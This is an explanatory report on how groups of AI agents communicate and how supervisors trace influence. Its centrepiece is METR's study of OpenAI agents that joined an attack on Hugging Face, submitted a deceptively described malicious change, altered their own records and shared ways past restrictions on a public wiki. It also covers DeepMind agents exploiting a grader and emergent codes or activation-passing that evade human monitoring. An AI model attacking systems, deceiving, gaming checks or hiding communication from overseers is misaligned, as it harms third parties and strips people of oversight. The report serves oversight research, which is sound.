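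An agent's own account of who influenced whom can be wrong. The agent that founded the board apparently believed that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise how much its own posts had prompted them. A supervisor who had only that agent's transcript could easily have made the same mistake.

Tracing can also show how far instructions spread. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts came from agents that had received assignments originating with it, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Many agents were already working on the same projects before this agent began to coordinate them, so an assignment did not necessarily change what its recipient did.

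### Twelve searches through the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million (about 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed around 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole collection once for each of twelve kinds of behaviour. Sol read the transcripts in sections, each containing as much text as the acting agent could see at one time. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports for the investigators.

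| What Sol searched for | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| Agents altering their own records | At least 96 transcripts contained small alterations |
| Deleting or editing messages on the board | Some agents tried, but none was seen to succeed |
| Helping other agents without a clear benefit | Many examples, including agents that risked failing their own task |
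| Manipulating their own chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it, and none did |
| Joint projects, team structures and evading security checks (three searches) | The investigators had no time to use much of the analysis |

The results depended heavily on how the investigators worded the search. An earlier search for deception missed the altered records, which the investigators discovered only through follow-up work. They then added a search specifically for alterations. It found the 96 transcripts but missed at least one known case, in the transcript of the agent that founded the board.

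Estimates of how common a behaviour was also depended on how it was defined. Sol classified at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in altering their records, and METR thinks it applied the criteria narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering.

False positives matter most for rare behaviour. The search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten results, of which three to six were real. A person can read ten results and discard the mistakes, but cannot easily find the cases that Sol missed. Investigators could estimate how many it missed by inserting known examples into some transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

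#### Why agents joined the attack

METR also had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag the reasons each one expressed. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' transcripts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

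The timing suggests that messages mattered more than the 25 assignments imply. About 20% of the agents on the board were participating when one agent confirmed that an attack could work, and participation then rose quickly to over 90%. Both findings can be true if most agents reacted to the news without being assigned a job.

The evidence for this is limited because METR did not have time to check the tags closely and because, as Macar and colleagues found, the reasons an agent expresses may have little effect on its decision. Other agents had been looking for ways into Hugging Face since the day before, so if the first agent had not posted its success, another might have posted its own a few hours later.

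### Scoring how much a message changed its reader

METR also tried to put a number on influence. In each section of a transcript, Sol picked out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something significant with it. Sol scored each of these reads from 1 to 5, according to how much the agent changed what it was doing. METR then squared the scores and added them up by topic and hour:

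weight of a topic in a given hour = Σ s²

Here s is the score of one read, and the sum covers every read of a message on that topic during the hour.

Squaring favours a few large reactions over many small ones. Suppose six agents each react to one message with a score of 2, and one agent reacts to another message with a score of 5. The squared totals are 24 and 25, so the second message ranks higher. Without squaring, the totals would be 12 and 5, and the first would rank higher. METR does not explain why it chose squares.

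Taking importance into account can noticeably change a topic's measured share of the messages. At the height of the attack, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the messages that the model classified as highly important. The attack accounted for most of the board's content by either measure, so that conclusion does not depend on the importance scores.

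The formula looks more precise than the data behind it. Matching reads to writes produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained. METR thinks some are duplicates and a larger number are messages that agents tried and failed to post. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 categories of work. METR merged two broad groups of these categories because the model could not reliably tell them apart.

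#### How the score differs from an intervention

An intervention compares an agent's behavior with and without a message, while METR's score compares its behavior after reading a message with what it had apparently been doing before. The two comparisons can give different results for several reasons.

An agent that changes course after receiving a message may have been about to do so anyway, as often happened in Hao and colleagues' experiment. METR's score would still count the change as an effect of the message, because it has no control condition without the message.

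Scores also depend on which message arrives first, as with likelihood-gain methods. In the case of the cancelled order, the second of the two necessary facts to reach the purchasing agent would probably score 5, and the first perhaps 1.

A message can also matter by keeping an agent from changing course. If an agent is about to give up and a colleague persuades it to continue, its actions look the same before and after the message. A model that scores messages by the changes that follow them would give this one a low score, even though deleting it would have changed the outcome.

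Finally, the score covers only direct readers. If one agent reads a discovery and rewrites it as instructions for fifty others, the score attributes what those fifty do to the instructions rather than the discovery. Rerunning the group without the original discovery would capture this indirect effect.

#### What validation would look like

METR reports no test of whether the scores are accurate, but it did test its reconstruction of when each action took place. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time and estimated the times in between. They then hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes of the real time.

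OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. METR notes that the larger test favours stretches with many known times, and that the worst prediction was about nine hours off. Users therefore know roughly how far to trust the timestamps and where they are likely to fail, but nobody has comparable information about the importance scores.

The simplest check would be to have people score a sample of reads without seeing Sol's scores, and then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. That would test whether Sol describes the transcript correctly, but not whether the message caused the change.

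A causal test may still be possible for a few agents, because 122 of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A researcher could cut off one of these transcripts right after the agent reads a message, replace the message with an unrelated one from the board, and have Sol choose its next action 100 times with each version. If the scores measure influence, replacing messages that scored 5 should change the choice much more often than replacing messages that scored 1. The researcher would not have to carry out any of the chosen actions. The test would miss effects that build up over many messages, and its results might not apply to the internal model that most of the agents used.

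Until someone runs such a test, the scores are best used to decide which messages to read first. They are convenient for this because a small share of the messages accounted for most of the total weight.

### Models as readers of large logs

The investigators relied on models for nearly everything they learned. Agents running on Sol, often with large groups of subordinate agents, searched the data, ran the analyses and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the messages and reports were hard to understand without much context. METR says it had to defer substantially to these agents.

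Some of the mistakes were ordinary errors that took a while to notice. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents.

More worryingly, Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

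METR worries that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Adding a second model as a reader does not necessarily correct this bias, because two copies of the same model are likely to share it, much as the agents in Batra and colleagues' debates ended up making the same mistakes.

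Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents ran on it. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. Using a model from another developer, or having people read a sample of transcripts in full, would provide a more independent check.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have done the work in the time available, and better prompts reduced some of the problems. The findings that are easiest to check, such as the text of a message or which agent wrote it, are therefore more reliable than counts of motives or accounts of how well the agents worked together.

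The terms of access also limited the investigators, who could examine transcripts only at OpenAI's offices but wrote parts of the report elsewhere. In one case, an agent was reluctant to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could no longer check the transcript to confirm this.

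OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but the published version was limited to 30 quotes and paraphrases the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redaction.

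### What other investigators could read

The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with three other cases in which people studied agents' messages.

| Question | Hugging Face | Public wiki | DeepMind experiment | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message? | Traceable for nearly all sampled messages | Only a name the agent chose | Traceable to one of 100 agents | An account, possibly with a person writing |
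| Who read it? | Often visible in transcripts | Visible only if the reader responded | Researchers could identify agents that were unaware of the cheating | Visible only if the reader responded |
| Could anyone rerun the agents? | Not most of them | Not outsiders | DeepMind could in principle | Not outsiders |

#### Posts on a public wiki

In late August 2026, four independent researchers found that agents had been using an old German wiki for programmers as a message board. Reuters reported that the researchers had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and also released the data. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how Willison turned the data into a database that anyone can search.

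The researchers collected about 18,000 posts by agents working on web research tasks. From these, they could establish much of what the agents had communicated and when. Activity began in May, jumped to about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Messages about time limits suggest why the agents cooperated.

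The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone can write that on a public wiki, so investigators needed other evidence of who ran them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, reports that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki right before the activity stopped. This suggests that OpenAI knew about the posts, but it does not prove that OpenAI ran the agents. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the "wiki incident", which Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, settled the matter.

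The number of agents is less certain. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the posts carried 3,700 different names, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. METR could check this for the Hugging Face agents because it had their transcripts. The wiki researchers had only the posts and no chains of thought, so they could not check, and they say that gaps remain in their understanding of exactly what the agents did.

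On 19 June an agent warned that someone seemed to be deleting the wiki's pages in alphabetical order, and agents began to adapt. An investigator can't tell from the posts which agents had read the warning and which had noticed the deletions themselves. With transcripts, the investigator could look for when each agent first learned of the problem.

METR had suggested that the founder of the July board might have taken the "zz" at the start of its messages from a name it happened to see. But the wiki posts, unlike METR's much richer data, show that agents had already used "ZZZ" at the start of page names in June. Mowshowitz argues that the wiki explains where the prefix came from, and says that OpenAI had left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood could investigate.

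Agents could have arrived at such a prefix more than once, so the similarity does not prove a connection. Willison suggests one possible connection, that training taught later agents which wiki to use from the start. That influence would not appear in any message, and removing messages from a conversation would not reveal it. An investigator would need to know how the model was trained, which was outside METR's scope.

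Volunteers have since looked for similar sites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they keep finding new ones. The volunteers can read what was posted there but usually can't tell who ran the agents, and much of what they have found is still unconfirmed.

#### A social network for agents

On Moltbook, a social network for agents, investigators cannot even safely assume that an agent decided to write a post. According to an opinion piece for the radio station WBUR (2026), people register the agents and direct them to post about particular subjects. Some people run several agents, or automated programs with hundreds or thousands of accounts, and can have them reply to each other to make a view seem popular. Others have found ways to post directly, although the rules allow only agents to post.

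Researchers have classified 228,000 Moltbook posts by content. This classification can show which subjects are common on the site, but not whether agents wrote the posts unprompted or at their owners' request. A thousand posts about a subject might come from a thousand agents or from one person with a program. To make these distinctions, a researcher would need the owners' instructions and a reliable link between accounts and owners, and public posts contain neither.

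#### Cheating in a recorded experiment

Google DeepMind had much better records because it had set up the agents' communication itself. According to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI research, DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and instructed them not to cheat. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library of every solution the automatic grader accepted. They could also report issues to the organisers.

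After about an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents used the flaw to pass the other 34. The method of cheating spread first through the shared library and later through messages between agents.

DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| What the agents did | Number of agents |
|---|---|
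| Cheated | 9 |
| Hesitated at first, then cheated | 5 |
| Refused to cheat and objected or raised the alarm | 24 |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62 |

An outsider who saw only the public board could not have produced this table. They would have seen protests from some of the 24 objectors, but could not have told which of the other agents saw the cheating and kept quiet and which never noticed it. The 62 unaware agents also show that agents may not read what others post.

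The five agents that changed their minds are the clearest sign of influence. They reported competitive pressure, since cheating agents were taking problems that honest agents were still working on. Some agents also saw the grader accept false proofs and concluded that the threat of punishment in their instructions was a bluff. Much of this influence did not come from messages, since a solved problem disappeared from the list and an agent could react to that without anyone writing to it.

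These explanations come from what the agents wrote, so they have the same weakness as the motives that METR tagged. DeepMind controls both the model and the environment, so it could test the explanations by, for example, repeating the run with a delay before solutions appear in the library, or letting agents keep a problem until they finish it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the paper as a case study, not a benchmark. The record can show how the cheating spread in this run, but one run isn't enough to tell how often it would spread or which channel it needed.

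#### The case for auditable channels

DeepMind's researchers argue that developers should give groups of agents open communication channels that people and other agents can audit. Clark sees the proposal partly as a response to the incidents at OpenAI. If agents tend to improvise channels when they have none, a supervisor may learn more by providing one and reading the messages.

The investigations somewhat support this argument. DeepMind could account for all 100 agents, while METR needed three visits and a specially assembled set of transcripts to reach similar coverage. The wiki researchers, who found their evidence by searching the internet, still don't know how many agents took part.

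Giving agents a way to report problems may also affect what they do. None of the agents in METR's transcripts tried to alert a human, and some of the few that considered it saw no way to do so. DeepMind's agents had a reporting tool, and several used it to describe the flaw and propose fixes. The models and tasks also differed, so the tool may not be why the agents behaved differently. A developer could easily test this by running the same group of agents with and without the tool.

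It is less clear that an official channel would stop agents from using others. DeepMind did not compare groups with and without one, and the Hugging Face agents exchanged files in several other places even when they had a busy board. Official channels can also spread misconduct, as DeepMind's shared library did.

Recorded messages are also of little use during an incident if nobody reads them in time. DeepMind's agents sent their reports to an address that no one was monitoring, and the other agents could not dispute a false proof or remove it from the library. To stop the cheating, a supervisor would have had to notice, understand and act on the reports within 27 minutes.

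## When agents' messages become hard or impossible to read

A recorded message helps a supervisor only if its words still mean what the supervisor thinks they mean. Groups of agents can gradually move away from ordinary language. They may develop their own conventions, give familiar words new meanings, compress sentences into jargon or codes, or stop using text and exchange numbers from their internal computations.

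### How a group settles on a word

The naming game shows how a convention can arise without anyone choosing it. Experimenters pair two agents at random and ask each to pick a name, such as a letter, from the same list. Both agents receive a reward if the names match; otherwise, both receive a penalty and see what the other picked. Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, describes experiments with groups of 24 to 200 agents. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. The groups still agreed on a name with all four models tested.

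*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which reports these experiments, also examined which name the groups settled on. The researchers ran the game 40 times with each of several two-name lists. The groups chose M over Q, X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. They chose F over J 24 times, which is weak evidence of a preference because 40 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When the list was the whole alphabet, individual agents already favoured A, and the groups adopted it.

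In other cases, the group had a bias that the researchers could not find in its individual members. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, reports in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that in later experiments, changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it. Small groups of agents that stuck to a different name could also get all the others to adopt it.

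A supervisor can easily read the log of a naming game and see when the group reached agreement. Identifying which message was responsible is harder, because the convention formed over many small interactions. Testing one agent beforehand would not reliably predict the outcome. The names in the game don't refer to anything, so these experiments can't show whether a convention would mislead a reader.

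### Fluent messages with private meanings

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate over a set of items. The training didn't reward grammatical English, and the agents' messages turned into repetitive strings that worked for bargaining but read like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how the press turned this into a story about a frightened company shutting down an AI with a secret language.

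*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) produced the same kind of drift on purpose. One model translated text into English, and a second translated the English into another language. The researchers then rewarded the first model only for the probability that the second assigned to the correct final translation. The English drifted badly because nothing in the reward required it to stay English. To counter the drift, the researchers rewarded natural-sounding text and tied the text to images.

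Messages between agents can sound natural and still mislead human readers. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to pick it out from others. In one version of the experiment, the listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right picture 96% of the time, while people reading the same descriptions did so 88% of the time. The paper calls this gap pragmatic drift. It arose because the two agents had adapted to each other, and it occurred even when the language was fluent and fitted the pictures.

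Readable messages can still convey something that an outside reader misses. Someone who has worked with a cautious supplier for years may know that "should be fine" means trouble. If a seller's agent wrote that and the buyer's agent had learned to read it the same way, the owner would see only a reassuring message, whereas gibberish would at least alert them to a problem.

### Slang in Emergence's simulated towns

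The agents in those experiments changed their language because researchers were training them. Agents whose models have finished training can also develop new expressions just by talking to each other for long enough. In 2026 Emergence, an AI company in New York, ran 80 agents for 16 days in eight simulated worlds. Seven of the worlds used a single model each, and the eighth used a mix. The agents held jobs, kept memories, earned money, voted and had reputations to protect. Baronchelli notes that nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

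SmarterArticles and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) give examples of what the agents came up with:

| Expression | Where it appeared | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "the ledger remembers" | Mistral agents | Past behaviour is on record and will count |
| "name-first" | Claude agents | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it |
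| "clean null" | OpenAI agents | A confirmed absence of a signal, treated as evidence |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek agents | An agent that makes tools for others |
| "cold read" | The mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result |

According to SmarterArticles, the share of messages that human reviewers could not follow reached about 55% for Gemini agents within the first days. It was around 50% for OpenAI's models, over 40% for Claude and about 20% for DeepSeek. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable.

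Messages can therefore contain new expressions and still be readable. The Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, yet they were among the easiest to read. A supervisor only has to look up a stock phrase once. Baronchelli distinguishes messages that were compressed, messages that relied on shared metaphors, and messages full of technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. A glossary would help with the first two but not the third.

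Some of the strangest sentences make sense once the reader knows the vocabulary. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Cold hands are independent reviewers, so three of them had checked and improved the paper. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage here means a tax on idle wealth, but knowing the individual words does not tell a reader what the valve is supposed to do. SmarterArticles argues that this sentence is also compressed English with recoverable parts, while Tech Times UK finds the rest hard to interpret even with the definition.

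It is also unclear how well another model could decode such messages. Thorne (2026), in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, asked ChatGPT for its reaction to Emergence's report and examples, but that doesn't test whether it can decode the messages. A proper test would be to give a model an unexplained message and the conversation before it, ask it to restate the message in plain language, and compare its answer with what the agents did next.

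The reported percentages lack a human baseline, which matters because an outsider would also fail to follow many messages in the internal chat of a hospital ward or a software team. Emergence also ran each world only once. It had announced the full transcripts but not released them when SmarterArticles published its account on 23 September, so outsiders could not check the counts.

Headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) nevertheless went further than the study. Baronchelli points out that the study did not show the agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding what they said.

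Mixing models may reduce the slang. In *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, Downes (2026) says the findings show less of it where agents ran on different models. But "cold read" appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world, and a single mixed world is too little evidence to recommend mixing models as a safeguard.

### Codes that shrink under time pressure

A more controlled experiment produced messages that are much further from English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) built a scenario in which an alien called a Veyru falls ill. One agent is with the patient and can report its symptoms, while another knows the medicine but relies on those reports. The patient gets worse if the agents take too long to communicate. The scenario runs for many rounds, between which the agents can hold a "postmortem" to discuss what went wrong and agree on better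 ways to communicate.

The agents began in plain English. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the study, says that one instruction had shrunk from a full sentence to "@D8fB" several rounds later, and that the other agent still understood and acted on it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the resulting languages as compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute to the meaning of the whole. They also report that the languages can form new words from existing pieces. Suppose a seller's agent wrote "T+v" for "Thursday, if the van is back". In a compositional code, the buyer's agent could work out that "F+v" means "Friday, if the van is back" without having seen it before. A supervisor who had decoded a few messages could then decode many others.

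The researchers built time pressure into the task, which gave the agents a strong reason to be brief. Nobody told them to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything. The study found that time pressure, capable models and access to the postmortem were all essential for the drift, so it gives little reason to expect agents to drift this far when they are under no pressure to be brief.

Once a language existed, though, new agents learned it just by seeing it in use, and so did weaker models that could not have invented it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) explains that these languages kept people from monitoring the agents for collusion or cheating, tracing how they reached an answer, or stepping in to replace one of them. It compares the codes to the shorthand in the Hugging Face incident, although the agents in that incident still used English labels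 such as "ASK" and "RESULT".

The same findings suggest two ways to recover the meaning. If weaker models can learn such a language by observation, a supervisor might train a trusted monitor in the same way. The monitor would still have to explain the language to a person, which is a different skill from using it. The supervisor could also save the postmortems along with the messages sent during the task. If the agents use plain words there to agree on what their abbreviations stand for, the postmortems would serve as a glossary.

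Pressure to be brief is common outside the laboratory, since every word a model writes takes time and costs money. In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues observe that agents in social simulations tend to use long and repetitive language, and propose a method for making it more concise. *When LLMs Develop Languages* goes further by having several agents invent compact notations for reasoning, with human readability explicitly not a goal. It then tests the notations and keeps those that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens.

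### Illegible reasoning during training

Reasoning can also become unreadable while the messages stay normal. Anthropic reported a case in the system card (the document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes the passage. During reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning became illegible in a few training environments when it worked on a task for a long time, filling with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to ordinary language shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

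The published example appears to come from a card game similar to solitaire. It contains fragments such as "K♣→t2", which probably means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and it uses skulls to mark where a plan fails. Someone who knows the game could decode some of the moves but would find it much harder to tell why the model preferred one plan to another. The post's author leans toward seeing this as compression rather than a language, and the example fits that view.

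If an agent's reasoning is unreadable but it returns to ordinary language in its messages, a supervisor who sees only the group's messages would have no sign that the reasoning was unreadable. Readable reasoning may not be truthful, but a supervisor can at least check it for contradictions, which is impossible when the reasoning is unreadable.

Anthropic found little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions in the training data. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 summarise and rate them. Researchers then reviewed summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. This method covers far more text than people could read, but a model can write a clear summary of a passage it has misunderstood. The finding is therefore more convincing about actions, which the transcripts record directly, than about the intentions behind them in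 the illegible passages.

DeepSeek had described a milder case in its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. R1-Zero, an early version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, produced text that was hard to read and mixed several languages. A reader who knew the languages could still follow some of it.

### Passing numbers instead of words

Some developers want agents to communicate without words. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) gives the argument for this. One agent turns its internal state h into a message l = f(h), and the other tries to recover h from l. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so the second agent can't fully recover h, and according to the paper, the errors should build up over a long exchange.

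A rough calculation shows that a model's internal numbers have room for far more information than text does. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. The 5,120 numbers that Qwen3-32B computes for one token at one layer take up 81,920 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. The receiving model may use only a small part of that, but a person reading the text would see none of it.

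*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) proposes a simple way to pass activations from one model to another. Both models start processing their inputs. The software pauses the receiver at a middle layer, takes the sender's activation for its last token, and either replaces the receiver's own activation with it or combines the two, for example by adding them. The receiver then continues from that layer and writes its answer. If the sender had just read that Thursday depends on the van, that condition could affect the answer without either agent writing it down for the other.

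*Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Fu, Min and colleagues, describes a way for one model to pass on much more information, by sharing its cache. For each token a model reads, it computes two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value, and stores them in the cache to avoid computing them again. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to select which earlier tokens to draw on, and the values are the information it takes from them. A small network must first be trained to convert the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and merge it with the receiver's own. Different models can then communicate this way.

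Zou, Yang and colleagues also remove the written reasoning in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Normally a model picks a word and reads it back before choosing the next one. Here, each agent instead feeds its final activation back into itself for a number of steps, without picking words. It then passes its cache, which includes the results of these steps, to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. The method needs no extra training.

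| Method | Reported accuracy | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | Up to 27% better than exchanging text | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Fu and colleagues | About 3–5% better than exchanging text, on average | About twice as fast |
| Zou and colleagues | Up to 14.6% better than baselines that included single models and agents exchanging text | 71–84% fewer output tokens and about four times as fast |

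The "up to" figures are best cases, and the three rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the sender conveyed anything specific. Experimenters can check whether it did by replacing the sender's numbers with those from another case, as they do with text messages.

These exchanges leave no conversation to read. The supervisor still has each agent's original input, the final text and, if someone saved them, the numbers the agents exchanged. Saving those numbers takes a lot of storage. The cache of Qwen3-32B takes up about 0.26 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 tokens would need about 260 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes as text.

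Interventions still work, because nobody has to read a message to delete or replace it. A supervisor could calculate leave-one-out scores or Shapley values for a group that exchanges caches and learn which agent's contribution changed the decision, but not what that contribution was. A probe could test for one property at a time, such as whether the cache contains information about the van. Methods that ask a language model to find the faulty message in a log would have no text to read.

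For now, this problem mostly affects groups of agents that a single operator runs on open-weight models, because exchanging activations requires access to both models' internal computations. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent have different owners, so they will probably keep using text.

### Keeping messages readable, or recovering their meaning

#### Requiring plain language

Developers can reward models for staying readable. DeepSeek did this with R1 by adding a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. However, a sentence with no clear meaning would still have scored perfectly if all its words were in the intended language. The gap between 96% and 88% in the picture experiment shows the same limit, since those descriptions were already fluent.

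Developers can also reduce the pressure that leads agents to develop codes. In GlossoGen's scenario, that would mean giving the agents more time or not letting them agree on abbreviations between rounds. A company would have to accept longer messages and higher costs.

#### Agreeing on terms

A glossary is useful only if agents apply its terms in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a test in which agents judge the same events, and a term passes if they disagree about it rarely enough. For example, the buyer's and seller's agents might both look at 200 past deliveries and say which ones had been "confirmed". When a decision depends on shared meaning, the agents may use only terms that have passed. The test is repeated to detect changes in meaning, and agents can renegotiate terms that no longer pass.

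This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But the test measures whether agents agree with each other, and the method, by design, does not rely on language that people can interpret. Two agents could agree perfectly on a meaning of "confirmed" that would surprise both owners. A supervisor could address this by having a person judge a sample of the same events and including that person among the parties that must agree.

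#### Translating with a second model

A translator would let people read agents' messages while the agents keep their shorthand. Translators are usually trained on messages paired with correct translations, which don't exist for a language that agents have just invented. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* tested a technique that doesn't need such pairs and found that it could translate agents' invented languages. Translation worked better when the agents' task had required them to talk about a wide variety of things. Languages from complex tasks with less variety were harder to interpret but could still be translated.

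*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* calls existing attempts to translate private codes unreliable. Large language models might do better with jargon like Emergence's, which is still mostly English. But they write fluently even when their translation is wrong, so fluency is weak evidence of accuracy. A supervisor should keep the original message and check whether the translation predicts what the receiving agent does next.

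#### Including people in the conversation

People who take part in the exchange can also influence the language. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn et al., 2025) compared vocabularies that developed among people, among language models, and between the two. The vocabularies that people and models developed together were more like those of people than those of models. This is encouraging for small teams in which a person regularly gives instructions and asks questions. In a group that exchanges tens of thousands of messages, a person could join only a small share of the conversations, and nobody knows how small that share can be before the effect disappears.

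Supervisors could measure drift by repeating the comparison from the picture experiment. Every week, they could give a person and an agent from the group the same sample of messages and ask both what the sender wants done. If the agent keeps answering correctly while the person does worse, the group's language is becoming harder for people to understand, even if every message still looks like English.

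## What people can do with transcripts and explanations

Most of the methods described so far produce something for a person to read, such as a transcript, a score or a list of suspect messages. Few researchers have tested what people can do with this output. The existing studies are small, and most of their participants were researchers, students or players of the board game Diplomacy.

### Reading and replaying a conversation

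*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with five Microsoft developers who had built groups of agents. A single task could produce more than 100 messages, which the developers saved in one text file and read afterwards. To test a fix, they had to run the task again from the beginning.

The researchers then built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a person return to any earlier message, edit it and have the agents continue from there. It saves every agent's state before each message, including the web page a browsing agent has open. Each edit starts a new branch of the conversation, and a diagram shows the branches side by side.

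They tested it on two failed runs by Magentic-One, the five-agent team that also produced some of the Who&When logs. One run had 71 messages (about 6,400 words) and the other had 90 (about 7,200 words). Six people with computer science backgrounds looked for the errors. Each used the full tool for one run and a version without replay or the diagram for the other. The participants knew the correct answer and had 15 minutes per run.

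Participants read for about 10 minutes before they tried an edit. Reading either run in full would take at least 25 minutes at 250 words a minute, so they had probably skimmed much of the conversation. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but they described the errors equally well with either version.

Eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing messages near the start. More than half of the group's 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading the first row. Some reasonable edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. For example, the browsing agent could follow only one instruction at a time, so asking it to visit three websites before replying didn't work.

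Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked. The agents' output was partly random, and an edit might have no visible effect until several messages later. Success can also be luck. If a group of agents gets the right answer 10% of the time regardless of edits, a person who tries five useless edits has a 41% chance of seeing the right answer at least once. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. AGDebugger makes this easier, but few people will do it in half an hour.

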